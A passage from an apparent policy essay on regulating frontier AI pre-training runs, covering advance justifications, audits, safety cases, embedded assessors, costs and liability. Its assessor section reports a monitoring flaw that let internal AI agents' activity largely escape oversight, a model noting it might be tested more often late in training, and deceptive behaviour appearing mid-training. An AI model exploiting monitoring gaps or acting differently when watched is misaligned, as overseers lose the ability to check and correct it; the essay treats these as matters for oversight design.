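A company could avoid the rule by **training in a country that doesn't have it**. Its home government could apply the rule to the company wherever its chips are. It could also require cloud providers to report large computing jobs they run for foreign customers, an existing American proposal that Belfield would build on. McKernon and colleagues would instead require any business that uses an advanced model to check that its developer has registered it. A bank, for example, could then refuse an unregistered model, but the check would come too late to stop anyone from stealing the weights during training.

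Belfield's more ambitious remedy is an international agency that would certify each country's rules, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This import restriction is more practical than it might seem because many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and they would need the cooperation of governments that currently compete over AI.

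### Who would check?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that California holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to verify that they keep them. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments to SB 53 that would have required a yearly outside audit of whether a developer followed its own protocol, starting after a delay so that the new auditing industry could grow. The final law left the audits out, but Illinois has since adopted them in SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues note. Around the start of September 2026, California passed a separate law that creates a framework for independent organizations to test models before release.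 Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, expects it to become outdated quickly.

A yearly audit might examine the 70-day run many months after it ended. The auditor could discover that the company had skipped the test on day 60, and this might lead the company to behave better next time, but it would be too late to make the company run the test during that run.

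California could give advance justifications some legal force without creating a new system, by making each one part of the framework that SB 53 already requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law bans materially false statements about whether a company has complied with its framework. A company that skipped the test and said it had followed its framework would then be breaking the law, though it could avoid this by amending the framework first.

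#### Safety cases

A reviewer could ask the company for a safety case (a structured argument) as well as a list of facts. Geoffrey Irving's *Safety cases at AISI*, published by the AI Security Institute in 2024, sets out the British government's plans for research on safety cases. Irving ties each safety case to "a particular training or deployment context", so a developer can write one for a training run.

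For the trillion-weight model, the company might argue that pre-training is acceptably safe because nobody can steal the weights, the model has no tools with which to act, and staff will stop the run if it becomes too capable. It would support each claim with evidence, such as the outside team's failure to steal the dummy copy for the first. A reviewer would ask whether that team was skilled, had enough time, and had a reason to try hard. The reviewer could also see from the second claim that the argument stops applying once the model gets a terminal for reinforcement learning.

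Irving wrote that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time, because the arguments would depend on experiments that researchers had not done. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also discusses what must still happen before safety cases can substantially inform decisions. According to *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a forum post that collects expert views, developers may produce some convincing safety cases before AI can cause a catastrophe, but they are unlikely to produce comprehensive ones for at least four years.

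These doubts mainly concern arguments that a very capable model is safe to *use*. Pre-training is a more limited activity, and a case for it can rest largely on security and test dates, which a reviewer can inspect. A regulator that accepts such a case should state that it covers only pre-training. Otherwise the company might later present the acceptance as proof that the government considers the model safe.

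#### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors, who work inside the company, could check facts that never appear in a filing. In METR's pilot at Anthropic, the evaluator found that changing one setting made the company's software misclassify internal AI agents' activity, which then largely escaped monitoring. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have honestly described its monitoring in a filing without mentioning the flaw.

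An assessor present during the example run could confirm that the company tested the model three times rather than ten, and that the archive stayed out of the data until day 45. Assessors can also examine partly trained models. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the output of OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test 2% of the time early in a reinforcement learning run and over 20% of the time later. A model may also show signs of deceptive behavior midway through training that are no longer visible in the released version. These tests can run during training, so they needn't delay it.

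But the strength of the assessors' position depends on their contract. OpenAI was allowed to redact any nonpublic information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident, apart from an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep editorial control, and say whether any redactions affect their conclusions. Under their proposal, assessors would take unresolved concerns to the company's board, and the most serious ones eventually to a government. Assessors who spend years in one office may also grow sympathetic to the people there. Rotating them regularly would limit this, but it would also remove people who know the systems.

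### What it would cost

No one seems to have measured the staff time that an advance justification would take. Belfield expects the burden to be light but gives no figure. If ten employees, each costing the company $1 million a year, spent three months on the filing and its amendments, the total would be $2.5 million, or between 0.5% and 1% of the cost of the run. Even if this estimate is several times too low, the paperwork is not a good reason to oppose the rule. Embedded assessors would take up more staff time, because employees would have to vet and supervise them and answer their questions.

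#### Delay

The cost of delay could be much larger. A 30-day review would cost $108 million to $216 million if all the chips stood idle, and perhaps $30 million to $65 million if the company recovered 70% of their value by using them for other work. It would cost very little if the company filed 30 days before it planned to start and the regulator answered on time. Companies would lose the most if they changed their plans at the last minute or if the regulator missed its deadline.

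*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization GovAI, provides some evidence of how regulation has affected release schedules. It covers 375 releases of language models by four American companies between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models weren't enforceable during that period. The problem seems to be shrinking, since Europeans missed no public release in the first five months of 2026.

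Regulation does sometimes delay models, though usually not the best ones. The EU's only wait for a model that was the highest-performing at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. An approval rule for training could probably have a larger effect than these delays suggest. A company that has trouble with European law can release its model elsewhere in the meantime, but the same training run produces the model for every market, so delaying it would hold up the model for customers in every country.

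#### Secrets

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes reducing the risk to trade secrets by limiting what each recipient sees. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including the model's design, compute, data and training methods. Other developers would see information about risks and safeguards, but only if they shared their own.

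For the example run, the company could publish its purposes, test dates and thresholds, and give the regulator the list of sources and the location of the chips. SB 53 already lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Redaction helps less if the regulator has poor security. A government file describing where several companies keep their most valuable weights and how they protect them would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. The regulator may be better off inspecting the most sensitive documents at the company's offices and keeping no copy.

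#### Smaller and open-weight developers

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt universities and most startups. California also reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* counts in the law's favor. But revenue is a bad measure for a rule about training, because a new company with rich investors and no customers could do the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run and face only the lighter duties. Spending on research and development would be a better test, because the run alone costs at least $250 million.

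Developers that publish their weights would find approval harder to get. Like Moonshot, they can't depend on filters, so a cautious regulator would demand lower thresholds from them. Lower thresholds are reasonable for dangerous abilities, but they could deprive hospitals, researchers and small businesses of models that they can adapt and run cheaply on their own computers. A regulator could limit this loss by allowing the training run and leaving the decision about publishing the weights until after the tests.

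#### Officials and other countries

If eight companies each started two large runs a year, a regulator would receive 16 filings. If five specialists spent a month on each, it would need about seven full-time staff, plus more to handle amendments. A government can afford that, but hiring qualified people is harder because AI companies want the same people and pay them much more. Kolt and colleagues think officials would need technical knowledge, secure systems, legal authority and independence, and that governments would have to build up this combination. Without staff qualified to read the filings, the requirement would achieve little, though it would also cost companies little.

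A country that adopts the rule alone risks more by requiring approval than by requiring only a notice. Few companies would move a 100,000-chip run abroad to avoid writing a document, but some might do so to avoid months of uncertainty. They might also keep their models out of the country's market. In the EU, Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of the releases that GovAI studied, although most of those cases had nothing to do with rules on training runs.

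Political support has weakened as well. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the US federal government has since opposed state regulation of frontier AI. However, SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and co-authors, so other states may soon follow one that acts first.

### Liability and later checks

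Legislators could leave training unregulated and make developers pay for any harm they cause. Each developer would then decide which tests and safeguards were worth having, and it knows more about its model than any official does. It would owe nothing for a harmless run.

Under a liability rule such as Anthropic's proposal for SB 1047, the damage might exceed what the company could pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the company and its insurers could pay at most $30 billion, its expected bill is $300 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the danger would be worth its price to society, but it would cost the company more than it saved in expected payments. Liability also depends on proving which model caused the harm and that the developer was careless.

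An advance justification could help with that last question. After an accident, a court could see that the company had expected a score of 10, got 17 and carried on. Companies would resist keeping such a record for the same reason. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators gave up liability provisions in SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

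The other alternative is to check models more strictly before anyone uses them. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on 7 December 2026 that would do this (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have to assess the risk of catastrophe before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign embedded evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger, and a state office could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

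The bill would address many of the dangers that appear before release, but it would do less about theft during pre-training. An assessment before internal use also wouldn't record what the company had expected. An evaluator who could watch the example run would see the score of 17 on day 40, but without a filing, the company could say that it had always expected 17 and planned to stop at 35.
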